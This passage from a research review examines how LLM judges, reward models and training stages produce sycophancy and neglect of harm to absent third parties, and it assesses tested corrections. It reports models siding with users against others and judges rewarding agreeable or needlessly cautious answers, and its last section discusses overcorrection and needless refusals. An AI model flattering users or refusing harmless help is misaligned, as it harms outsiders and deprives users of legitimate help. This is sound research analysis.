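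The evidence against any role for preference training is weaker. Tülu 3 already excused both sides in 97.5 percent of disputes after fine-tuning, which left little room for an increase. Preference training reduced the share of disputes in which Tülu 3 blamed at least one side from 2.5 to 0.6 percent. For OLMo 3, that share fell by about a third, from 18.9 to 12.4 percent. SmolLM3's measured sycophancy fell instead, but part of the drop may come from more unreadable verdicts, which count as not sycophantic.

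The averages also hide opposite changes. When OLMo 3 replied to authors at fault, preference training increased comforting answers from 74.0 to 87.6 percent but reduced acceptance of the author's framing from 87.7 to 70.5 percent. This resembles ELEPHANT's preference data, where the clearest differences were in manner.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues also scored training examples for sycophancy, using the average difference between a model's internal activations when it agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed. Fine-tuning and preference examples had broadly similar scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from fine-tuning.

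This comparison may understate the role of preference data. Preference training depends on the difference between chosen and rejected answers, so the average score of all answers matters less than whether the chosen ones score higher, as they did in all three families.

Much of the fine-tuning data came from frontier models that had already had preference training, so SmolLM3 or Tülu 3 could have inherited the effects of that training by imitating those models' answers. The study also does not isolate the effect of human labels in the preference stage, because Tülu 3's developers used GPT-4o to rate answers for its preference data.

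The two 2026 studies therefore revise the earlier account but do not refute it. Preference labels somewhat favor agreement with users, particularly in certain moral disputes, but a model can become highly sycophantic before preference training begins. The Meta study audited human labels without training a model on them, and the study of training stages did not vary the labels, so how much the labels contribute to sycophancy remains unknown.

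### An absent spouse is still an identified victim

The spouse or friend in a Reddit dispute is absent, like the warehouse's neighbors, but is a specific person rather than a statistical victim. The poster typically describes what this person did and how the two are related, so q, the chance of noticing the person in the formula for an evaluator's score, is close to 1. There is also only one such person, so N is 1 and N^r equals 1 whatever the value of r. Such a case therefore can't show how a model responds to the number of people affected. A model that excuses the poster may be discounting the other person's interests (a low k), or it may only be avoiding an uncomfortable reply.

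The flipped disputes illustrate this limitation. A quarrel retold from a spouse's side is still an ordinary request for advice, but retelling the warehouse question from one neighbor's side would single out that neighbor from the other 39,999, so it would no longer be a test of statistical victims.

Some individual examples do affect strangers. The park trash in ELEPHANT may bother later visitors, whom GPT-4o's reply did not mention. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a tenant's daughter became ill after the landlord ignored black mold, and the tenant plans to lower the landlord's ratings with fake reviews from several accounts. The landlord is an identifiable victim, while the future tenants who would rely on the reviews are statistical ones. The answer that the researchers endorse recommends one honest review, which protects both. Nobody appears to have sorted the posts or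 claims in these datasets by whether the wronged party is one person or many, although this would be an easy way to get preliminary evidence.

The Meta study's measure of stakes would not do this, because it rates how much mistaken agreement could harm the user in the conversation. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin in favor of agreeable answers increased from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Neither change shows how raters respond when someone else is at risk.

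*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) uses 450 cases involving elderly patients, children and animals, and varies the caregiver's preferences while keeping the medical facts fixed. Models switched to inappropriate care substantially more often when the caregiver preferred it. Overall, it made little difference whether the patient or a caregiver expressed the preference. A careful adviser should usually resist the caregiver more, because an adult patient may sometimes accept a worse treatment for herself, but a caregiver who chooses it harms someone else. The models' failure to resist caregivers more is a form of insensitivity to third-party harm, even though the patient is described in detail.

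How well models protect an absent person may also depend on who that person is. Cheng and colleagues found that models were more likely than average to recognize that the writer of a post was at fault when the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and less likely when it mentioned a husband, boyfriend or mother. This result shows that identifying the absent person does not guarantee equal treatment, but it does not establish a preference for protecting women, because the writers' own gender and the kinds of dispute probably varied with the relationship mentioned.

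### Better reward models are not consistently less biased

A reward model could repeat or correct any neglect in its labels, so developers might hope that choosing a better model would help. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, 24 of which had published scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. In one test, the models scored two continuations of a short text, one that fitted a social stereotype and one that contradicted it.

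Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of .56) and religion (.52), but not about gender (−.37). In a separate test that changed only the pronouns in a sentence, the benchmark score was almost unrelated to the size of the gender bias (−.09). With only 24 models, a correlation weaker than about .41 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so the gender result is better read as showing no clear improvement than as evidence that higher-scoring models stereotype more.

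An average can hide these differences. Leading reward models favored continuations that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but favored stereotypical ones for gender and profession. These opposing preferences partly cancelled out, so the overall score was near zero.

Five leading reward models were tested on Moral Stories, where each option contains an action and its consequence. They gave the higher score to the action that followed a social norm in 88 to 95 percent of pairs, although the prompt did not state the norm. Of the five, Eurus-RM-7B was the most accurate on this test but had the lowest RewardBench score. These results are encouraging for harms that an answer states, but they do not show that a reward model would infer an unstated harm, such as the warehouse's exhaust.

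The wording of the request mattered more than the choice of model in some tests. In the "utilitarianism" test, models choose the more pleasant of two situations. On the standard questions, the five models chose correctly between 42 and 59 percent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. With an explicit request for a pleasant situation in the prompt, their accuracy rose to between 69 and 79 percent. On a test of commonsense morality, adding an instruction to the prompt raised the accuracy of INF-ORM-70B, the highest-ranked of the five on RewardBench, from 39 to nearly 100 percent.

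The low initial scores therefore don't show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. Likewise, a reward model that fails to penalize the diesel answer might be able to recognize the harm but treat it as irrelevant to a request for lower electricity bills. Despite its name, the utilitarianism test doesn't vary the number of people affected, so it can't be used to estimate r.

### Asserted concern and vivid description

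If pre-training text is a source of neglect, the way people write about victims might affect what a model learns. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) used passages about animals to test which features of such writing change a model's judgments.

The researchers wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages, with each pair differing in one of ten features. One pair described an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft. In the moral version, freeing it was a duty and leaving it was cruel, while the neutral version referred to a protocol and the risk of obstruction. For each feature, the researchers trained one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They repeated this with five random seeds for Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B.

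Each trained model was then tested on 50 questions, each with two prewritten answers. Both answers acknowledged the animals' welfare, but only one concluded in their favor. The score is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the favorable answer minus that of the other. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the usual threshold.

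| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty instead of tentative claims | +0.192* | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174* | +0.073* |
| Emotion words | +0.171* | +0.043 |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164* | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162* | +0.029* |
| Severe instead of mild harm | +0.103* | +0.110* |
| Immediate instead of distant past | +0.069* | +0.069* |
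| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064* | −0.072* |
| Hedged language | −0.142* | −0.095* |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that writers should assert a position instead of neutrally describing a scene. The results for moral vocabulary support this advice, but they do not show that vividness in general weakens concern, since narrative structure and severe injuries are also vivid and both increased concern. In the sensory version of the trapped-animal passage, a crew member feels cold steel and hears claws scraping on a duct. These details may direct attention to the setting instead of the animal's suffering.

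The choice of test answers could explain part of the pattern. Answers that don't favor the animals often cite tradeoffs or individual choice, so they may sound more tentative than answers that clearly do. Training on hedged text could make tentative wording more probable without changing the model's view of animal welfare. The study also used small models and only 100 passages per training run, and several of the largest effects in Llama almost disappeared in Mistral.

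Both models had preferred the favorable answer on 48 of the 50 questions before this training, so the passages mostly strengthened or weakened an existing preference. Llama's score started at 0.774. It rose to 0.891 after training on passages with moral vocabulary and fell to about 0.717 after training on the neutral versions.

Bhatia and colleagues found that writing about deaths becomes less emotional as the toll rises. Combined with the result for emotion words, this suggests how a model could learn from text to give less weight to large disasters, but nobody has tested the combination. Brazilek and Dunn did not compare passages about one animal with passages about thousands, and their test measured which conclusion a model rated more probable, not how it would grade someone else's answer.

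### Which stages of training are likely sources

The evidence is strongest that pre-training is a source of moral leanings in general. Both of Brazilek and Dunn's base models already favored animal welfare, and Raiyan's LLaMA base model gave more to an identified child before instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues found that differences between base models can survive identical preference training. These leanings include concern for others as well as possible neglect of them, so we should not expect pre-training to push every judgment toward the user.

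Later training can change these leanings. Brazilek and Dunn report that in related work, training on a helpfulness dataset weakened compassion for animals that earlier training had instilled. *Social Priors* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can also change the balance between users and third parties. Models chose between tasks that would help different beneficiaries. The original model favored helping the user over a third party by 1.57 on the fitted scale, which means choosing the user's task about 83 percent of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. In a version fine-tuned on an antisocial portrayal, the difference was 0.15, or about 54 percent. The gap narrowed because fine-tuning made helping anyone less attractive and reduced the appeal of helping the user the most, so third parties did not gain.

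The criteria given to a judge can have a similar effect on the model it trains. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with an LLM judge that followed different rubrics. They chose 20 desirable-sounding values that seemed likely to reward agreement. For each value, a language model wrote one rubric emphasizing it and another emphasizing its opposite. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the one for user-centricity treated users as the authority on their own situation. Neither rubric gives a judge a reason to consider the warehouse's neighbors.

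After 1,000 training steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasized the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for the opposing rubrics and 37.9 percent for a neutral judge. The difference between the paired rubrics was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps, and by the end it was positive for all 20 values. This is direct evidence that a judge's instructions can pass a bias toward the user to another model. But the effect was small, and the researchers had selected values likely to produce it. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

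Human preference labels remain a plausible source of neglect, but there is much less evidence against them than their reputation suggests. Raters favor comforting answers and, in Chatbot Arena, more agreeable responses to mistaken moral claims. No study has shown that raters penalize answers for protecting a large group, or that they give too little weight to increases in the number of victims.

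## Trials of possible corrections

A developer can try to reduce neglect without knowing which stage of training caused it. Changing the prompt is the easiest method, and Raiyan tested several changes on models deciding how much of an imaginary $5 to donate. Other researchers have altered a model's internal activations, a judge's scores or the labels that train a chatbot. None of these trials measured how an LLM judge weighs harm to a large group outside the conversation.

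The gap between identified and statistical victims can shrink because statistical victims receive more or because the identified child receives less. Only the first helps the people whom the bias neglects, so a smaller gap does not by itself mean that a correction worked. The table shows how each of four additions to the prompt changed average donations, compared with the original prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Identified child | Statistical victims | Gap before | Gap after |
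|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson about the bias | No change | −$0.18 | $0.36 | $0.54 |
| Reason step by step | +$0.26 | +$0.01 | $0.17 | $0.42 |
| Reason about the victims' feelings | +$0.51 | +$0.39 | $0.17 | $0.29 |
| Reason about welfare per dollar | +$0.15 | +$0.40 | $0.17 | −$0.08 |

### Lessons and warm-up exercises

In Experiment 2, the lesson about the bias used the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and whose rescue attracted more than $700,000 in donations. After reading it, the models gave the identified child as much as before but gave statistical victims less. The only exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which gave the identified child less and did not reduce its gifts to statistical victims.

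The overall pattern is the reverse of the one in the human experiment by Small and colleagues, where the lesson reduced gifts to the girl, although Raiyan calls it a close replication. In the summary of interventions, Raiyan also lists the lesson as reducing the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, but in the main results the gap widened. The 0.19 appears to be the size of the fall in donations to statistical victims.

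The instructions may explain why the lesson backfired. The models were instructed to answer as a person would, then given a lesson saying that statistics seldom move people. A model that followed both would give less to statistical victims. A warning about the bias might not backfire in a judge's prompt that lacks the instruction to answer as a person would, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to help.

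Experiment 5 tested a way to change the models' approach without mentioning the bias. Before the donation task, some prompts set five arithmetic problems, while others asked for one-word feelings about things like a baby. The models gave the identified child $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the emotional exercise, but gifts to statistical victims were only slightly higher after the emotional exercise. The reported averages imply that the identified child received about 8 cents more than statistical victims after the arithmetic and 50 cents more after the emotional exercise.

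Raiyan concludes that arithmetic reduces the effect by 84 percent, but that figure compares arithmetic with the emotional exercise. The experiment had no group without a warm-up, so it cannot show how much arithmetic lowered donations and how much the emotional exercise raised them. Models in the control groups of Experiments 4 and 6 gave the child $2.94 and $3.00, which suggests that the emotional exercise had the larger influence. Arithmetic did not make models more generous to statistical victims, so if it narrowed the gap, it did so by reducing what the child received, as it had in the human experiment on which Raiyan based this one.

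### Telling a model how to reason

In Experiment 6, an instruction to reason step by step raised the identifiable victim effect from d = 0.15 to d = 0.41, and one to reason about the victims' feelings raised it to d = 0.28. Only an instruction to compare lives saved per dollar and maximize total welfare removed the effect (d = −0.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

Even the ordinary instruction told models to consider the donation's impact, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. These considerations should have favored statistical victims, if anyone, yet almost all of the extra money went to the identified child. This may be because only the child's story included a promise that the gift would help, so models had more information about impact in the child's case.

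Raiyan proposes instead that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more sympathetic, but acknowledges that nobody has checked this against the models' written reasoning. This explanation is doubtful for any model that had no hidden chain of thought and followed the required format, because such a model would have stated its donation before writing any reasons. The wording of the instruction could have changed that model's donation without any step-by-step reasoning.

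The instruction to maximize welfare is the most promising of Raiyan's corrections because it closed the gap mainly by raising donations to statistical victims. It raised them to $3.23, almost the same as the $3.22 given when models reasoned about feelings. The two instructions differed mostly in their effect on the identified child, who received $3.15 under the welfare instruction and $3.51 under the feelings instruction. The welfare instruction is therefore better for a developer who wants consistent treatment, but not for one who cares only about how much statistical victims receive.

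An average near zero can also result from opposite errors in different models that cancel out. GPT-5.2 already gave more in response to statistics in Experiment 1, and an instruction that corrects a model like Kimi K2.5 might push GPT-5.2 further in that direction. A developer would need to test the instruction on the model that will serve as the judge.

Raiyan recommends that developers put a similar instruction in system prompts, telling the model to consider impact per dollar, the number of beneficiaries and cost-effectiveness. The experiment did not test this wording; it used a different instruction in a donation task. The proposed wording supplies a moral theory as well as a method of reasoning. A judge that followed it would add up the harms to the warehouse's neighbors, and a strict contractualist would reject that aggregation. The judge could include those harms only if it had already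 identified the neighbors as people the exhaust reaches.

Results from moral dilemmas support the view that reasoning is not a general remedy. Lee, Song and colleagues found that reasoning reduced omission bias on average, but Sauter and Schirmer found that turning on models' built-in reasoning only slightly changed the models' sensitivity to added context.

### Did side-by-side evaluation halve the effect?

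Experiment 4 compared separate with joint evaluation. When models read about only one kind of victim, they gave $2.94 to the identified child and $2.78 in response to the statistics (d = 0.14). Raiyan reports that joint evaluation halved this effect to 0.07.

The second number compares donations from models that read only about the child with donations from models that read about both the child and the statistical victims. The average in this combined condition was $2.85, about halfway between the averages for the child alone and the statistical victims alone. Donations made after reading both descriptions would fall near the middle even if the models' preference for the child had not changed, so the second number would still be about half the original difference.

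In the same experiment, models also compared the recipients directly by dividing $5 between Rokia, a general fund for millions of people in the food crisis, and themselves. On average they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept $1.31. (These add up to $5.06, and rounding alone cannot account for the extra 6 cents.) The gap between Rokia and the fund was $1.19, compared with 16 cents when models evaluated them separately. Rokia received about 66 percent of the money that models gave away.

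This contradicts the claim that comparison removed half of the effect, but it does not prove that comparison strengthened the preference. With a shared budget, each dollar for Rokia is a dollar less for the fund or the model, so even a slight preference can move a lot of money. By contrast, Kogut and Ritov found that people's greater willingness to help a single victim reversed when they evaluated one victim and a group together.

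It's also unclear whether the models made a mistake. If a dollar does as much good given to Rokia as to the fund, a donor who values everyone equally loses nothing by giving it to Rokia. A better test would have the fund help two children for the cost of helping her, so that models that still favored Rokia would be giving up help for a second child.

### Rating sums of money alone and together

Joint evaluation had a much clearer effect on how models respond to size. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. They fitted a curve in which the strength of the rating is

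β · x^ρ,

where x is the amount of money and β sets the overall scale. The exponent ρ plays the same part as r in the formula for an evaluator's score. A value of 1 means that the rating rises in proportion to the amount.

When nine instruction-tuned models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The larger sum is 60 times the smaller, but with an exponent of 0.2 its rated intensity would be only about 2.3 times as high, and with 0.01 the two ratings would be nearly the same. The usual human estimate is about 0.88, though it comes from choices between gambles rather than ratings.

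Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated amounts while seeing their own earlier ratings, and then rated all 40 outcomes together in one list. A second study repeated this with percentage changes in a stock price. The table shows the range of exponents for these two models.

| How the models rated outcomes | Gambles | Stock prices |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
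| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All together in one list | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

The list let the models compare outcomes, but it also changed the format, and a model may spread its ratings across the scale simply because it is filling in a list. The middle condition helps check for this because the models still rated one outcome at a time, and their ratings still became more proportional on average. However, the runs varied widely. In some, the ratings were nearly proportional, while in others they barely differed between small and large amounts.

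A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, had an exponent of about 0.07 when it rated amounts separately. This suggests that pretraining alone can produce the compression. Marks and Vollberg treat the result as preliminary because it comes from an earlier dataset with slightly different prompts, and the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test.

Some models chose sensibly despite their compressed ratings. Five of the nine instruction-tuned models accepted a gamble at least 94 percent of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure payoff, and at most 10 percent of the time when it was lower. Formulas based on a model's own ratings did not reliably predict its choices better than formulas based on money alone.

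### What this suggests for judges

A judge that scores one answer at a time resembles a model that rates one amount at a time. If its penalty for harm grew as the number of hospital stays raised to the power 0.2, going from 4 stays to 400 would multiply the penalty by only 2.5. With an exponent of 0.95, the same increase would multiply it by about 79. On this evidence, a developer who wants scores to reflect the number of victims should show the judge other cases.

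Comparing two answers may not give a judge enough reference points. Marks and Vollberg's models were given 40 amounts of the same kind, whereas a judge reading the two warehouse answers has to weigh four hospital stays against $40,000. A developer could instead show the judge several reference cases, with harms ranging from one hospital stay to thousands and a suitable penalty for each. This proposal extrapolates from the ratings of money and still needs to be tested.

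The results may not apply to victims. It is reasonable for £12 to feel less than 60 times as good as £0.20, because both sums go to the same person and neither changes that person's life much. But 60 injuries happen to 60 people, so rating them as less than 60 times as bad as one injury would be much harder to defend. A model might also handle money more proportionally than lives because its training text contains so many calculations with prices. In Experiment 4, models that saw both kinds of victims still favored the identified child, so joint evaluation might bring r closer to 1 without changing k, the discount on people who seem remote.

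When rating outcomes in separate prompts, eight of the nine instruction-tuned models also rated gains as more intense overall than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 near the top of the scale and equal losses about half as high. If a judge treated the owner's savings as a gain and the neighbors' illness as a loss, this tendency would favor the diesel answer. But the models were rating their own imaginary winnings and losses, and the pattern mostly weakened or disappeared when they could compare outcomes.

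### Rules and rubrics that mention outsiders

A developer could also add a rule telling the judge to consider harm to people outside the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, a model already chose between answers according to written principles. Such a rule would be easy to add, but the judge might not follow it. To measure its effect, a researcher could have the same judge grade the same answers with and without the rule, then repeat the comparison with different numbers of people harmed.

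Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* that general principles such as AI constitutions tend to focus on safety guardrails and have not been enough to stop chatbots from siding with users. They say this when introducing their own method, and they did not test a constitution that tells models to consider outsiders.

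A rubric can be more specific than a principle. In the warehouse case, it could tell the judge to list everyone besides the user whom each answer affects, estimate how many people would be harmed and how badly, and compare the total harm with the difference in the user's savings. The list addresses q, the chance that the judge notices a harm, and the estimates address r. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a rubric.

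The nearest tested example is in *HEARSAYBENCH*, where a judge must list the constraints it can read in the prompt before scoring. It may then penalize an answer only for advice that conflicts with something on the list. This prevents the judge from marking answers down for imagined problems, but it would also stop the judge from penalizing the diesel answer, because the owner's question never mentions the neighbors. A list of affected people would have to include people the judge can reasonably infer. The benchmark's judge agreed closely with human annotators, but the researchers had also revised its rubric over several rounds to increase agreement, so the listing step may not explain the result.

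*LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who set up LLM judges, includes a question about how a task affects different populations. This question might prompt a developer to consider third parties before writing the judge's criteria. The paper proposes the checklist as good practice but doesn't test whether developers who use it build judges that weigh harm differently.

A judge's rubric can influence a model trained on the judge's verdicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics emphasizing values such as supportiveness slightly increased inappropriate agreement in such models. A rubric that emphasized outsiders might have a similarly small effect in the other direction, but only a training experiment could measure it.

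### Activation steering

A researcher can also change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its instructions. Sauter and Schirmer did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model moral dilemmas with and without added text about consequences, suffering or a close relationship, and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. For each pair, they subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction for the added text. They then averaged these directions, giving more weight to pairs in which the addition had made the model more willing to break a moral rule.

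While the model answered new dilemmas, they changed its activations from h to

h + α · s,

where s is the average direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. They then rescaled the result to its original length. Across 32 dilemmas that they had not used to find the direction, positive values of α made the model respond more to the added text and negative values made it respond less.

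At α = −5, steering overcorrected: the average response went past zero, so the added text now made the model less willing to break the rule. Researchers can adjust the steering strength to look for the point where the response reaches zero, which is harder to do with a written instruction. Instructions to ignore the added text reduced the response more than steering at −5 did for consequences, but not for suffering or relationships. Steering also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points.

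Correcting a judge would mean removing the influence of the hostages' screams while keeping the influence of the number of hostages. The main experiment does not show that steering can separate these influences, because it applied each direction to the matching kind of added text. It also tested one small model making its own moral choices. Steering has been shown to change a model's sensitivity to context, but using it to correct a judge's neglect is still a proposal.

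### Recalibrating a judge's scores

Another method corrects the judge's scores afterwards, without changing the judge. A judge is calibrated if people prefer the first answer in 70 percent of the cases where it gives that answer a 70 percent chance of being preferred. Multicalibration requires this to hold within many groups of cases, such as those where the first answer is longer. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that learns the corrections from human preference labels, using the judge's original scores and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ.

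In tests on five datasets, the method reduced the typical error linked to answer order by about 64 percent, to answer length by 60 percent and to the model family that wrote the answers by 46 percent. It also raised the judge's accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It can correct some biases the researcher has not named, but naming them reduced the remaining error on every dataset. A developer could therefore add a group for answers that harm outsiders.

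The method is limited because it treats human preferences as the truth. Suppose people choose the diesel answer in 60 percent of cases like the warehouse, and a judge that accounts for the exhaust gives it only a 20 percent chance of being the better answer. Calibration would push the judge's figure up toward 60 percent and count this as an improvement. The paper acknowledges that the method inherits the limitations of its human labels. One of its five datasets concerns safety, but the researchers counted the more helpful answer as correct, so the rise in accuracy on that dataset, from about 63 to 69 percent, is not evidence that the judge became better at recognizing harm.

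The same method might reduce neglect if it used better labels, which could come from raters who know how many people each answer would harm, or from calculated costs like the $120,000 in the warehouse case. But the method's guarantees weaken for rare groups, and a developer might have few labeled examples in which ordinary advice harms thousands of strangers.

### Giving outsiders a veto

Pluralistic preference optimization changes the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed it for personal advice, where chatbots often take the user's side. A model reads the user's message, lists other people the advice could affect and keeps the few most relevant. For a user who wanted AI to write reviews of conference papers, the model kept the papers' authors, the conference official in charge and the user's partner.

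A copy of the model then writes several answers. Some respond directly to the message. Others respond to prompts that present the situation from another person's viewpoint, which makes it likely that some answers will challenge the user. The model classifies each answer as endorsing or challenging the user, then simulates whether the user and each affected person would find that acceptable. In each training pair, the preferred answer is one that everyone accepts, and the other is one that at least one of them vetoes.

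Training on these pairs had large effects. When users announced that they intended to cause harm, the share of answers endorsing the plan fell from 34.4 to 3.4 percent, excluding answers that took no clear side. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the share of cases in which the models excused the poster fell from 75.0 to 34.1 percent. The share of disputes in which they excused both sides fell from 62.9 to 26.6 percent. These results show that labels that take other people into account can change how a chatbot behaves, even when the model itself produces them.

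The method is much better suited to identifying who is affected than to accounting for how many people are. The conference papers' authors share one simulated voice, and so would the warehouse's neighbors, whose veto would have the same force whether there were four of them or 40,000. The neighbors might also get no vote if the model listed only the owner's employees, customers and family. The method could therefore raise q without improving r. The disputes in its tests also mostly involve particular people, not statistical victims.

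A veto can also give outsiders too much weight. The method does not add up gains and losses, so a neighbor who faces an expected cost of $3 could block an answer that would save the owner thousands. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose vetoes to keep a majority from overriding a minority. That makes sense when advice could seriously hurt one person, but less so for electricity, transport or medicine, where almost every useful option imposes a small risk on someone.

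### Overcorrection and needless refusal

Overcorrection is easy to test in the warehouse case because the case has a break-even point. The diesel answer saves the owner an extra $40,000 and costs each neighbor an expected $3, so the neighbors' total cost equals the owner's savings at about 13,300 neighbors. A judge that adds up costs impartially should prefer diesel below that number and batteries above it. A judge that ignores outsiders will choose diesel at every number, and one that rejects any harm to them will reject diesel even when the exhaust reaches only 100 people.

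Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' measures also check for overcorrection. They count how often a model excuses posters who were in the wrong, how often it blames posters who weren't, and how often it blames both sides of the same dispute. A model that blamed everyone would score perfectly on the first measure and very badly on the other two. The equivalent check in the warehouse case is the version with a clean power source, where a judge that still invents a harm to the neighbors is overcorrecting.

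Even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefits when serious harm to outsiders is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions resemble the diesel case, and a new rubric raises the number that a judge catches from 4 to 16. Suppose it also makes the judge wrongly reject the best answer to 5 percent of the other 980 questions, or 49 of them. Each additional catch prevents a net loss of $80,000, because the diesel answer costs the neighbors $120,000 and saves the owner an extra $40,000. If each false alarm costs a user $20,000, the rubric prevents losses of $960,000 and causes losses of $980,000. (The rates and the cost of a false alarm are invented.)

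Refusals need a separate check, because a chatbot can avoid harming the neighbors by declining to help. If the batteries harm nobody, the battery answer is worth $20,000, a refusal is worth nothing, and the diesel answer has a net cost of $60,000. A judge should therefore rank a refusal above the diesel answer. But if training contains many comparisons between those two and few that include the battery answer, the chatbot may learn to refuse when it could have given harmless advice. Developers can reduce this risk by including helpful alternatives, such as the battery answer, in the comparisons and checking that the judge ranks them above refusals.

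The risk is greater with a judge like GPT-4o, which was more lenient than users toward ethical refusals in Pasch's study and rewarded empty apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's. Telling such a judge to protect outsiders might strengthen its preference for cautious wording without improving its estimates of harm. Reinforcement learning could then amplify a slight preference for needless refusals, just as it can amplify neglect.
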